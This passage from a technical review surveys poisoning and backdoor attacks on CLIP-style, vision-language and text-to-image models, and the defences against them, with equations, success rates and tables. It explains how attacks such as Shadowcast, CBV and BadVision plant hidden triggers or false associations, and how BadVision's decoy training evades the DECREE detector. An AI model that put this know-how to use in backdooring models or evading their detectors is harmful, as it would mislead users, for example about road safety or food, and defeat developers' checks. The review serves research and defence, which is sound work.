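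They also examined Wikipedia, a source of text for many datasets and of images for some multimodal ones. Dataset builders use periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if an editor soon reverts it. They cautiously estimated that, without practical obstacles such as bans and limits on editing, an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles this way.

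Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning. The publisher lists a hash of each original file, and the user discards any download that does not match. The maintainers of six affected datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had none. Websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures, which changes their hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, the smaller of Carlini and Terzis's two collections, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

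There seems to be no documented case of a real attack poisoning a multimodal model. Carlini and colleagues knew of none, and searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owners and pictures since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions they found one, which was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. NIST's 2025 list of real poisoning incidents doesn't include a vision-language model either. This is not very reassuring, because the search covered only those two datasets and its last snapshot dates from August 2022. A competent attack would also leave clean accuracy intact, so its victims might have nothing to report.

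### Defences during training

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, the first defence designed for the pre-training stage. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's own caption with the caption closest to the image in a pool of random captions. A clean photograph of a deer usually gets another caption about deer. A deer photograph with a poisoned caption about trucks also tends to get a caption about something else, because its link to trucks is still weak early in training. The rest of the data gives that link little support, whereas correct pairs about the same subject reinforce one another.

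The RoCLIP defence cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% (15 of 16 target images) to 12.5% (2 of 16), and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 9.6% to 6.6% on a model trained with a million image-caption pairs. A year later, the same three researchers published tests on the full 3 million pairs, with RoCLIP set to swap captions every second pass. Accuracy fell much further in these tests, from 19.4% to 5.8%, and the average loss over ten image collections was nearly 10 percentage points.

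Those later tests appear in Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), *Better Safe than Sorry*, which introduced SafeCLIP as a replacement. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs became indistinguishable from clean ones after just one pass through the data. SafeCLIP therefore tries to separate them before normal training starts. It first trains the image and text encoders separately, which places the deer photograph near other deer photographs and the truck caption near other truck captions. After one pass of contrastive training at a very low learning rate, it sorts the pairs by the similarity of image and caption. The best matches form a "safe" set, which SafeCLIP uses for further contrastive training. It uses the remaining pairs only to train the two encoders separately. The safe set grows by 1% of the data per pass.

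In the paper that introduced it, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning attacks from 93.75% to 0%, and that of most backdoor attacks to nearly 0%. The model trained with SafeCLIP had 18.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 19.4% for the undefended model, but its average accuracy across ten datasets was slightly higher.

Both methods represent a whole image by one vector and a whole caption by another, which can hide a mismatch in the details. The method of Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, published in September 2025, compares regions of the image with individual words. Let C(u, v) be 1 minus the similarity between region u and word v. Optimal transport looks for weights T(u, v) that solve

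minimise Σ T(u, v) · C(u, v), with T(u, v) ≥ 0 and fixed totals for each region and each word.

This resembles planning deliveries from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost, with image regions as the warehouses and caption words as the shops. Each region must send out its whole allotment, so the total is low only if most regions closely match words in the caption. The defence then gives each image the caption with the lowest total from a pool of 10,000, much as RoCLIP does with its cruder comparison.

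Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against five attacks on three datasets. The attack success rate was 0% in 13 of the 15 combinations, 0.3% in one, and 6.25% in targeted poisoning of MSCOCO, where the rate was 25% with SafeCLIP and 43.75% with RoCLIP. They report no loss of clean performance, and average zero-shot accuracy over ten test datasets rose from 10.4% to 13.1%. That gain warrants some caution because their figures for the undefended model are identical to those in the 2023 RoCLIP paper, which used 24 training passes, while Zhang and colleagues used 32. The known drawback is extra computing, which they acknowledge could be a problem on very large datasets but do not quantify. Their main experiments also do not include an attacker who adapts to the defence, so it is too early to conclude that it would withstand one.

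### Repairing a model after training

Many users download a finished model and cannot retrain it from scratch. For them, Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the suspect model on clean image-caption pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs barely helps, and a patch backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after it. CleanCLIP adds an objective that compares each image with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy. The model then learns about images and text separately, which weakens the false link between them that makes up the backdoor.

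With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the patch backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 10.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. The added objective alone almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy fell to about 13%. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's public CLIP by fine-tuning it on a dataset with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then repaired it. The repair cut the success rate from 94.6% to 17%, which is still too high for any important use, and left clean accuracy at 57%, compared with 59.6% for the original model. The method also depends on having clean pairs similar to the original data. When the pairs came from MSCOCO instead, the patch still worked 29% of the time and accuracy dropped to 15%.

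The BadCLIP attack defeats CleanCLIP. Its designers optimised the trigger so that its embedding lies close to the target class, which makes the false link much harder to unlearn. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) found that BadCLIP still worked 90% of the time after CleanCLIP was applied, and reported that no known defence during training or fine-tuning had brought this rate below 10%. The paper proposed screening images when the model is in use. Combined with CleanCLIP, the screen had a 0.909 probability of rating a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one. This is useful, but the screen would still miss some attacks or reject a fair number of clean images.

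*CleanerCLIP* (2024) then proposed a stronger repair, motivated mainly by BadCLIP. In tests reported in *BadCLIP++* (2026), this repair cut BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%, but the newer BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time after it and 99.98% of the time after CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy in the repaired models was between 53% and 55% whether or not the backdoor had survived, so the owner could not have told from accuracy which repair had failed.

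### Finding the poisoned pairs

Huang and colleagues look for poisoned images in the training data by training a model on the whole suspect dataset, poison included, and then finding images whose vectors are unusually isolated. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 images contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image rarely shares a batch with another. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore usually clean images, whose vectors are far from its own.

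One of their scores makes this precise. Let d(x) be the distance from image x to its k-th nearest neighbour. For an image q with nearest neighbours o₁ to oₖ,

score(q) = (1/k) Σᵢ d(q) / d(oᵢ).

A score near 1 means q is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score means q is isolated. Huang and colleagues filtered with a version that also adjusts each ratio for the number of dimensions in which the local data vary.

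For the patch backdoor, a poisoned image had a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. They also ran the older defences against the same attacks:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (patch attack) | Patch | Clean-label patch | Blended image | Targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 75.9% | 100% |
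| RoCLIP | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SafeCLIP | 17.2% | 0% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Filtering | 16.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Filtering and an added training objective | 17.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last four columns give attack success rates. In the blended attack, the trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. In the clean-label attack, the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention the target. Poisoned images with plausible captions can also enter during fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

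Filtering alone lowered clean accuracy by up to one percentage point. It was also less effective against some triggers not shown in the table. A photo-filter effect still worked 9.6% of the time, and a mixture of three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time. The added objective reduced both rates to 0.3% or less. This objective resembles the extra training in RoCLIP and SafeCLIP and also improves accuracy, so the 17.4% in the last row does not show that filtering leaves accuracy unchanged.

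SafeCLIP's failure on targeted poisoning contradicts the 0% reported in the SafeCLIP paper, but the two attacks were probably quite different. Huang and colleagues seem to have used a single target image, which would have received about 230 false captions at their poisoning rate, whereas the SafeCLIP experiments divided the poison among 16 images. If Huang and colleagues did use only one target, the 100% and the 0% in the last column each describe the result for one photograph, and more targets would be needed to resolve the contradiction. Defences in this literature also tend to do worse in the papers that propose their successors than in the papers that introduced them.

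Scoring a dataset of this size takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs. Training twice takes far more compute, roughly 100 GPU-hours each time. Detection also depends on the encoder. With a vision transformer, a newer design than the network used for the table, a clean-label poisoned image had only a 71% chance of outscoring a clean one, although that attack worked just 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using the older type of network for detection, then training any desired model on the filtered data.

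Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who controls training and penalises high scores on the poisoned images. Detection improved slightly. This is an odd test for web poisoning, where the attacker controls only the data, and it covers only one strategy. An attacker could also add so many poisoned images that they become one another's neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the default score did only a little better than chance, though comparing each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored its performance. Poisoning a tenth of a web-scale dataset would be very expensive. Attacks like BadCLIP, which optimise triggers to look natural to the encoder, might be a more realistic threat, but Huang and colleagues did not test BadCLIP.

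Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original Conceptual Captions data, with no poison added. Many of the isolated images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, which helps explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which appeared 798 times. The researchers suspected that this repetition had created a backdoor by accident, so they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any photograph to the cake caption. They found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model. A similar pattern worked 99% of the time on a public model released by the OpenCLIP project.

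As a control, two similar searches for a pattern that meant "great white shark" produced patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the cake, because its search began from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches began from random noise. Universal patches show that ordinary models have similar weaknesses, so the cake may not be a backdoor in the full sense. Still, the 798 copies, which apparently nobody planted on purpose, make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate that Carlini and Terzis needed.

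## Poisoned training pairs that look correct

A photograph of a deer captioned as a truck can go unnoticed in a web-scale dataset because nobody looks at most of the data, but anyone who saw the pair would delete it. Developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully. They commonly turn a pretrained vision-language model into an assistant by training it further on images with detailed descriptions or answers, a stage called visual instruction tuning. An attacker poisoning this stage needs pairs that look correct to a person who checks them.

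Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, built such pairs and used them to make models misread a whole category of ordinary images.

### How the attack works

Shadowcast involves an original concept, which the model will misread, and a destination concept, which it will report instead. Suppose these are Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Each poisoned pair starts as an ordinary photograph of Biden, x_d, with a text saying that it shows Biden. The attacker then looks for an altered copy, x_p, that the image encoder E places close to some photograph of Trump, x_o:

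minimise ‖E(x_p) − E(x_o)‖, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker creates the poisoned image with the same kind of search used in an evasion attack, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. A reviewer sees a picture of Biden with a text about Biden, but the language model receives that text with vectors typical of Trump.

In the main experiments, the encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so training can fit the pair only by changing how the rest of the model responds to those vectors. The model learns to output "Biden" when it receives them. An unaltered photograph of Trump later produces similar vectors, and the model identifies him as Biden.

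A caption for a picture of a salad might list the ingredients without saying that the meal is healthy, which would teach the model little about healthiness. Xu and colleagues therefore had one model caption each picture and another rewrite the caption to stress the destination concept.

### Wrong names and misleading advice

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They tested each attack on 200 new images of the original concept.

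The first experiment tried to make the model mistake Trump for Biden in one task and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light in the other. An answer counted as a success if it gave the intended wrong identification and did not mention the correct one. With 30 poisoned pairs, under 1% of the data, the attack worked more than 60% of the time. With 50 pairs, it worked more than 95% of the time in the Trump task and more than 80% in the engine-light task.

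In the second experiment, the attacker's goal was to make the model describe junk food as healthy, or playing video games as good for children's physical health. Given a picture of a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model produced praise for the fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to classify whether each answer conveyed the attacker's message, and its classifications matched human ones 99% of the time. They report that 50 poisoned pairs can be enough for this attack as well. People rated the answers as coherent, though slightly less relevant to the picture in the junk-food task.

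LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already called video games good for physical health in about half the test images, so a 50% success rate for the video-game attack would mean that the attack had no effect.

Xu and colleagues found that the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean one in all four tasks. The models scored about 56 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and about 60 on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. Results were similar with a second model, MiniGPT-v2, where 50 poisoned pairs produced attack success rates above 50%.

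### Transfer and compression

An attacker may not know which model a developer will fine-tune. Xu and colleagues crafted poisoned images using InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack was weaker but still generally worked, and it succeeded more often as they added poisoned pairs. The exception was the junk-food task with images crafted on MiniGPT-v2.

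The attack stayed effective in three of the four tasks when the researchers applied JPEG compression to every training image, although compression might be expected to remove such faint alterations. It improved in most cases when they allowed for compression while crafting the images. Neither random cropping and resizing during training nor rewording the questions put to the model stopped the attack.

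These results are encouraging for an attacker, but they come from four tasks and a small training set. Fifty pairs made up about 1.4% of the data, over a hundred times the poisoning rate that worked on CLIP. Xu and colleagues did not show that 50 pairs would be enough among hundreds of thousands, and they tested no defence designed to detect poisoned data. Shadowcast also failed in a later independent test, described in the section on measuring stealth.

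### An attack with no trigger

Only the subject of the user's picture activates Shadowcast. The first condition for a backdoor, F(x) ≈ y(x) for clean inputs, therefore fails for ordinary pictures of the original concept. The model behaves normally only outside that concept, so the attack is targeted poisoning of a subpopulation.

The attack can affect many users, since anyone who asks about the concept is likely to get a wrong answer. But it is much easier to detect than a backdoor, because a developer who asked the poisoned model about twenty pictures of Trump would almost certainly discover it.

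The developer would have to think of asking about the poisoned concept, though. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and 20 of them concern that concept. An attack that works 95% of the time makes the model fail 19 more questions, which lowers its score by 0.19 percentage points. VizWiz and GQA presumably contain few check-engine lights, so stable scores on them are weak evidence that the model hasn't been poisoned. A test of the right concept would reveal the attack, but a general-purpose model covers too many concepts for anyone to test each one thoroughly.

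Users might notice errors the developer missed if they already know the right answer. Most people would spot a misnamed president. But a driver who has to ask what an engine warning light means may believe a model that says the car is low on fuel, then fill the tank and keep driving with a faulty engine. Misleading advice about food or exercise could go unnoticed for even longer, because such advice is often wrong only by degree and people expect models to have odd opinions.

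### Plausible captions with a trigger

In *CBV* (May 2026), Guo, Qin and colleagues combined innocent-looking training pairs with a trigger. In their main test, the model was meant to write "dog" instead of "person" when the trigger was present, and to describe people correctly otherwise. A developer who tested it on ordinary pictures of people would then find nothing wrong.

CBV doesn't change any captions, so comparing the captions in a poisoned dataset with the originals would not reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues classify Shadowcast as dirty-label because its attacker writes new texts and cannot poison an existing dataset by changing the images alone. Shadowcast is still clean-label under the definition used here, since each text matches what a person sees.

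The poisoned images come from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At each step t the model computes a score s, the direction in which the picture xₜ becomes more probable. CBV adds two terms to it:

s′ = s + λ₁ ∇ sim(picture, triggered image) + λ₂ ∇ sim(picture, triggered caption).

Both similarities are cosines in CLIP's shared space, and the two λ values set the weight of each term. The result should look like a natural photograph but have the features of an image that contains the trigger. A mask limits the changes to the parts of the picture most important for recognising its subject, because noise is easy to see in a plain background.

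Guo and colleagues tested CBV and ten earlier attacks on four vision-language models, poisoning 5% of the training data. The ranges below cover all four models.

| Attack | Success, captioning | Success, answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks with altered captions | 88–95% | 88–94% |
| Shadowcast | 56–58% | 63–66% |
| Five clean-label attacks from image and video classification | 7–15% | 5–14% |
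| CBV | 84–88% | 84–86% |

The older clean-label attacks barely worked. Guo and colleagues suggest that these attacks carry enough information to change a class label but not a description. The figures for Shadowcast are harder to interpret because the original attack has no trigger, so the test presumably used an adapted version.

CBV's trigger is a universal perturbation, which can mislead an unmodified model too. The poisoning probably still contributed most of the effect, since the perturbation's designers did not aim it at dogs. The attack also worked on captions 78% of the time with a simple patch as the trigger, and 74% with noise.

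The evidence for stealth is weaker than the rest. Guo and colleagues measured how closely poisoned images resembled the originals with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, which is lower for pictures that look more alike. The mask improved SSIM from 0.55 to 0.71 and LPIPS from 26.5% to 23.8%. They give no such scores for the earlier attacks, so their claim that CBV's images look more natural is supported only by example pictures. An SSIM of 0.71 means the image has changed quite a lot. They say they aimed for a natural look rather than closeness to the original. That aim is reasonable when the reviewer has never seen the original.

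Performance on clean inputs fell more than the paper's phrase "nearly no degradation" suggests. On LLaVA-1.5, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human-written captions, dropped from 131.2 to 121.1, and question-answering accuracy dropped from 78.2% to 74.9%. InstructBLIP lost about 1 CIDEr point and 3 percentage points of accuracy. Most other attacks in the comparison did similar damage to LLaVA-1.5's captions. An owner with an identical model trained on clean data could notice a gap of this size, but few owners would have such a model. Reducing the poisoning rate to 2% would do less damage, but at that rate the attack worked only about 60% of the time.

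### Nightshade and text-to-image models

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text-to-image models. It was designed for artists and other image owners to use against companies that scrape their work without permission. If enough people poison their pictures before posting them, a model that trains on those pictures gets worse.

A Nightshade image might show a dog and have a caption about a dog, but contain hidden features of a cat. The model learns to associate the word "dog" with cat features, so it generates cats when a user asks for dogs. Nightshade hides features of the replacement concept because the model will output a picture, whereas Shadowcast hides features of the concept under attack because the model will be given pictures of that concept.

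Poisoning such models can be feasible even though they train on hundreds of millions of images, because the poison for "dog" competes mainly with the clean data about dogs. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image-text pairs, more than 92% of the concepts that Shan and colleagues counted each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

Nightshade tested its attack on 121 objects and art styles in four models. One model was trained from scratch on a million pairs. The others, Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained and were updated with 100,000 new pairs. A CLIP classifier checked whether 1,000 generated images per concept showed that concept. With 50 poisoned images, 70% to 80% of the output showed something else, and with 200, more than 84% did. Images from the clean models failed this check less than 8% of the time. Pictures that still showed the right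 concept were often malformed, such as a dog with six legs.

An attack using crudely mislabelled images needed 500 to 1,000 samples for similar results, and an automatic check for mismatched captions found 89% of those images. The same check found 47% of the Nightshade images, and removing them lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered it by less than 6 points. Nightshade also transferred between models, with success rates of 72% to 90%.

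These sample counts can mislead because the number needed depends on the amount of training data. A hundred poisoned images were enough when they made up about 0.1% of a modest update. For the model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned samples equal to about 2% of the clean data related to the concept, and that number grew in proportion to the clean data. About 600,000 images in LAION-Aesthetic, or 0.1%, have captions that mention dogs. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning "dog" in a model trained from scratch would take at least 12,000 images, which is too many for one artist but possible for a large group.

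The damage also spread to related concepts. With 200 poisoned images for one concept in SDXL, the closest concepts failed 94% of the time and unrelated ones 5%. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid the damage by rewording the prompt. This spread makes the attack less precise than Shadowcast was designed to be, and easier for a developer to discover by accident.

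Poisoning enough concepts leaves hardly any normal behaviour, which turns an integrity attack on individual concepts into an attack on availability. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, the model's FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) rose from 15.0 to 39.6. A model that outputs random noise scores 49.4. The attack used 25,000 poisoned images, about a fifth of the training data if the update again contained 100,000 clean pairs.

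Nightshade needs less lasting stealth than most attacks. The poison has to get past the people and filters that prepare the data, but the damage can be visible afterwards, since the purpose is to make scraping expensive.

### Uptake and countermeasures

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program in early 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. By March 2025 it had been downloaded more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). The same laboratory also makes Glaze, a tool meant to prevent imitation of an artist's style. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) put combined downloads of the two at almost nine million in June 2025. These figures do not show how many poisoned images reached a training set, or whether any commercial model was damaged.

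The public release also let anyone building a detector generate as many poisoned examples as they wanted. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the available tools to poison their own images and trained a detector on the results. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Shan and colleagues had tried mostly general-purpose filters, whereas this detector had learned to recognise Nightshade's alterations.

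LightShed also undoes the poisoning by reconstructing the hidden pattern δ̂ from the image and subtracting it (x_clean = x − δ̂), as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. This works because the patterns have a regular structure that a network can learn. Removal hurts artists more than detection does, because a company that can clean the pictures can train on them anyway. Shan and colleagues had argued that a company able to detect Nightshade would leave those pictures out of training, which is what the artists wanted.

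Removing protective noise from images may no longer require specialised tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary image-editing models by asking them to remove noise from protected pictures. This defeated six protection schemes and produced better results than LightShed on one of them, Mist. The researchers then designed new protective patterns to resist the editing model, but it still removed them. Nightshade was not among the six schemes, but it relies on the same kind of faint alteration and would probably fail too.

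Developers worried about Shadowcast could clean their fine-tuning images in the same way, which would probably work better than JPEG compression. CBV's changes might be harder to remove because they come from a diffusion model and resemble the natural detail an image editor is meant to keep.

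## A compromised image encoder inside a larger model

A developer who cleaned every fine-tuning image could still end up with a backdoored model, because the image encoder usually comes from someone else. Many developers keep the encoder's weights frozen while they train the other parts. The LLaVA models use a version of OpenAI's CLIP, and MiniGPT-4 uses an encoder called EVA. Anyone who tampers with a popular encoder may affect every model that others build on the altered copy.

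*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called BadVision. The attacker takes a public encoder, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and publishes the result. The attacker needs the clean encoder's weights and some unlabelled photographs (5,000 in the experiments), but no knowledge of the models that will use the encoder.

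*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) had already described the same route into image classifiers. It also covers a second attacker, the company that trains the encoder. A developer can avoid a malicious republisher by downloading the encoder from its original source and checking the file's cryptographic hash, but these steps don't help if the company that trained the encoder is the attacker.

### How BadVision works

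The attacker chooses a target image, such as the Mona Lisa, and wants the encoder to give any picture with the trigger the same vectors as that painting. Ordinary pictures should keep their original vectors. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored one and Δ the trigger. Training minimises a weighted sum that includes

L_target = − average of cos( f′(x + Δ), f(x_target) ) and

L_clean = − average of cos( f′(x), f(x) ),

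where both averages run over the attacker's photographs. These are the two conditions for a backdoor, applied to vectors instead of answers. A third term, described below, helps the backdoor escape detection.

The language model receives vectors typical of the target image and uses them to answer the user's questions, rather than reciting a learned sentence. LLaVA described a triggered photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum. In another example, a user asked the model whether to keep driving at the same speed. With the clean encoder, it pointed out a red light and recommended slowing down. With the backdoored encoder and the trigger, it described a safe, tree-lined road and recommended carrying on. It then also approved an immediate left turn. The false answers are consistent because they all describe the same scene, so a follow-up question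 might not expose the error.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Liu and Zhang first optimise it on the clean encoder, so that it already moves images part of the way towards the target, and then alter the weights. A universal pattern alone is not enough. With an unmodified encoder, it succeeded on 10% to 53% of images on LLaVA, depending on the collection, and hardly ever worked on MiniGPT-4.

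### LLaVA with and without the trigger

BadVision succeeded on 100% of triggered images with LLaVA and on 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. An attack counted as a success if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target image. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, the false activation rate was 0%.

Liu and Zhang also measured how the backdoor affected LLaVA's ordinary abilities. The last two columns below give their results for BadEncoder, which they adapted to the same model.

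| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Clean encoder | BadVision, no trigger | BadVision, trigger | BadEncoder, no trigger | BadEncoder, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| VizWiz captions (CIDEr) | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| GQA questions (accuracy) | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
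| VQAv2 questions (accuracy) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| POPE, hardest version (F1) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if certain objects are in a picture, and its F1 score combines how many of the real objects the model finds with how rarely it reports one that isn't there.

Without the trigger, BadVision lowered scores by at most 0.6 points on the questions but by 4 to 5 points on the captions. The paper calls this nearly no effect, which is fair for the questions but slightly understates the drop on the captions. An owner could measure the loss only by comparing the encoder with a clean copy, and an owner who had a clean copy would use that instead.

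With the trigger, the captions had almost nothing to do with the picture. The model answered 35% of the questions correctly, but this is weak evidence that it could still use the picture, because more than a third of the questions had yes-or-no answers and it got 54% of those right, about as many as by guessing. On open-ended questions its accuracy was 15%.

The same encoder worked just as well inside the larger LLaVA-13B, with no further training by the attacker. Fine-tuning the encoder on 30,000 clean images did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded about 94% of the time. However, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the changes images undergo as they spread online could destroy the trigger. BadVision also appears in later sections on the common test of stealth and on removing backdoors by weight projection.

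### Why BadEncoder ruined LLaVA

BadEncoder's objective contains almost the same L_clean term, which is meant to preserve performance on clean inputs. In the original experiments, a classifier built on a backdoored CLIP encoder scored 96.7% on STL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, compared with 97.1% for the clean version. A white square in the corner of the image activated the backdoor 99.8% of the time.

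Jia, Liu and Gong also tested a smaller encoder without the term. Accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, as expected, but the attack success rate also fell, from 99.7% to 9%. The damaged classifier no longer recognised the attacker's own example of the target class, so mapping other images to the same place in the vector space rarely made the classifier choose that class. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer therefore has a reason besides stealth to preserve clean performance.

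In LLaVA, BadEncoder produced the intended caption only about 2% of the time, and the model was useless with or without the trigger. On clean images, the backdoored encoder's vectors had an average similarity of about 0.55 to the original encoder's, compared with 0.95 for BadVision.

A ten-class classifier can tolerate large changes in its vectors, as long as the vectors for different classes, such as trucks and aeroplanes, stay distinct. It may also use only a short summary of the image, often around 512 numbers. LLaVA uses a much longer and more detailed set of features, and it needs those details to describe where each person is standing. The attacker therefore has to preserve the features that the larger model uses, and a good classifier score is only weak evidence that they have been preserved.

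BadEncoder did not cause this collapse on MiniGPT-4, where it worked 99% to 100% of the time and left the COCO caption score at 69.0, close to BadVision's 70.0 and not far below the original 74.0. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP has less capacity than EVA and could not hold both behaviours. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because in their own tests a simplified BadVision, without the optimised trigger or the defence against detection, kept a similarity of 0.955 on clean images with the same CLIP encoder. The white square or the way they adapted BadEncoder may also have contributed.

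They also tested whether poisoned captions could have the same effect as changing the weights directly. They planted backdoors in two CLIP encoders using Carlini and Terzis's method and BadCLIP, then measured how similar triggered images became to the target image. The similarity rose by at most about 0.03. A caption such as "a photo of a banana" has too little detail to make an image match one exact scene. Poisoned captions can make CLIP misclassify a picture, but this result suggests that they give an attacker much less control over how a larger model describes it.

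### Searching for the smallest trigger

Most methods for finding backdoors in classifiers check each class for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. An encoder has no list of classes, so *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DECREE, a detector that doesn't need one.

Like Carlini and Terzis's z-score, it relies on a side effect of the backdoor, which makes the encoder give triggered images similar vectors whatever they show. In one backdoored encoder, the average similarity among 1,024 random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

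DECREE searches for a pattern t and a mask m, where m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to average cos( E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ) ) > 0.99.

The norm ‖m‖₁ sums the mask's values, which measures the size of the trigger. The search looks for the smallest trigger that makes the encoder produce similar outputs for different images. Dividing that trigger's size by the largest possible size gives a value between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the image that the trigger has to replace. A clean encoder needs a large trigger, so DECREE flags an encoder if the value is below 0.1.

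The defender needs only a modest set of images, which can come from a different source than the encoder's training data. In tests on 444 encoders, DECREE missed 3 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. All the backdoors were strong, because Feng and colleagues included only backdoored encoders that reached a minimum level of attack success.

They also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to spread out the vectors of triggered images. This raised the value to 0.14, enough to escape detection, but cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%, so an attacker would apparently have to choose between a reliable backdoor and a hidden one.

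### How BadVision escaped

Liu and Zhang found a way around that choice. They kept the vectors of triggered images close together and made the encoder less sensitive to every other pattern. During training, they repeatedly search for a decoy δ, a pattern that makes images look alike to the backdoored encoder but differs from the real trigger. The third term in the objective then makes the encoder respond to the decoy as the clean encoder would:

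L_decoy = − average of cos( f′(x + δ), f(x + δ) ).

This trains the encoder against the kind of search DECREE performs. DECREE flagged every encoder attacked with BadEncoder, giving each a value under 0.1. For BadVision the values were 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, both close to those of the clean encoders. The unmodified CLIP encoder scored 0.223, so raising the threshold would not have helped.

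The results for partial versions show what made the difference:

| Version of BadVision on CLIP | Similarity to target | DECREE value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither refinement | 0.658 | 0.181 |
| Decoy training only | 0.658 | 0.072 |
| Optimised trigger only | 0.809 | 0.051 |
| Optimised trigger and random decoys | 0.805 | 0.093 |
| Optimised trigger and searched decoys | 0.851 | 0.220 |

With the optimised trigger alone, BadVision scored 0.051, so DECREE would have detected it. A faint pattern across the whole image was not enough to evade DECREE, even though DECREE looks for small patches. The decoys contributed most to evading detection, and random ones were not good enough. The first two rows are harder to explain, since adding decoys to the plain version made it easier to detect. The score evidently isn't a simple measure of a backdoor's strength.

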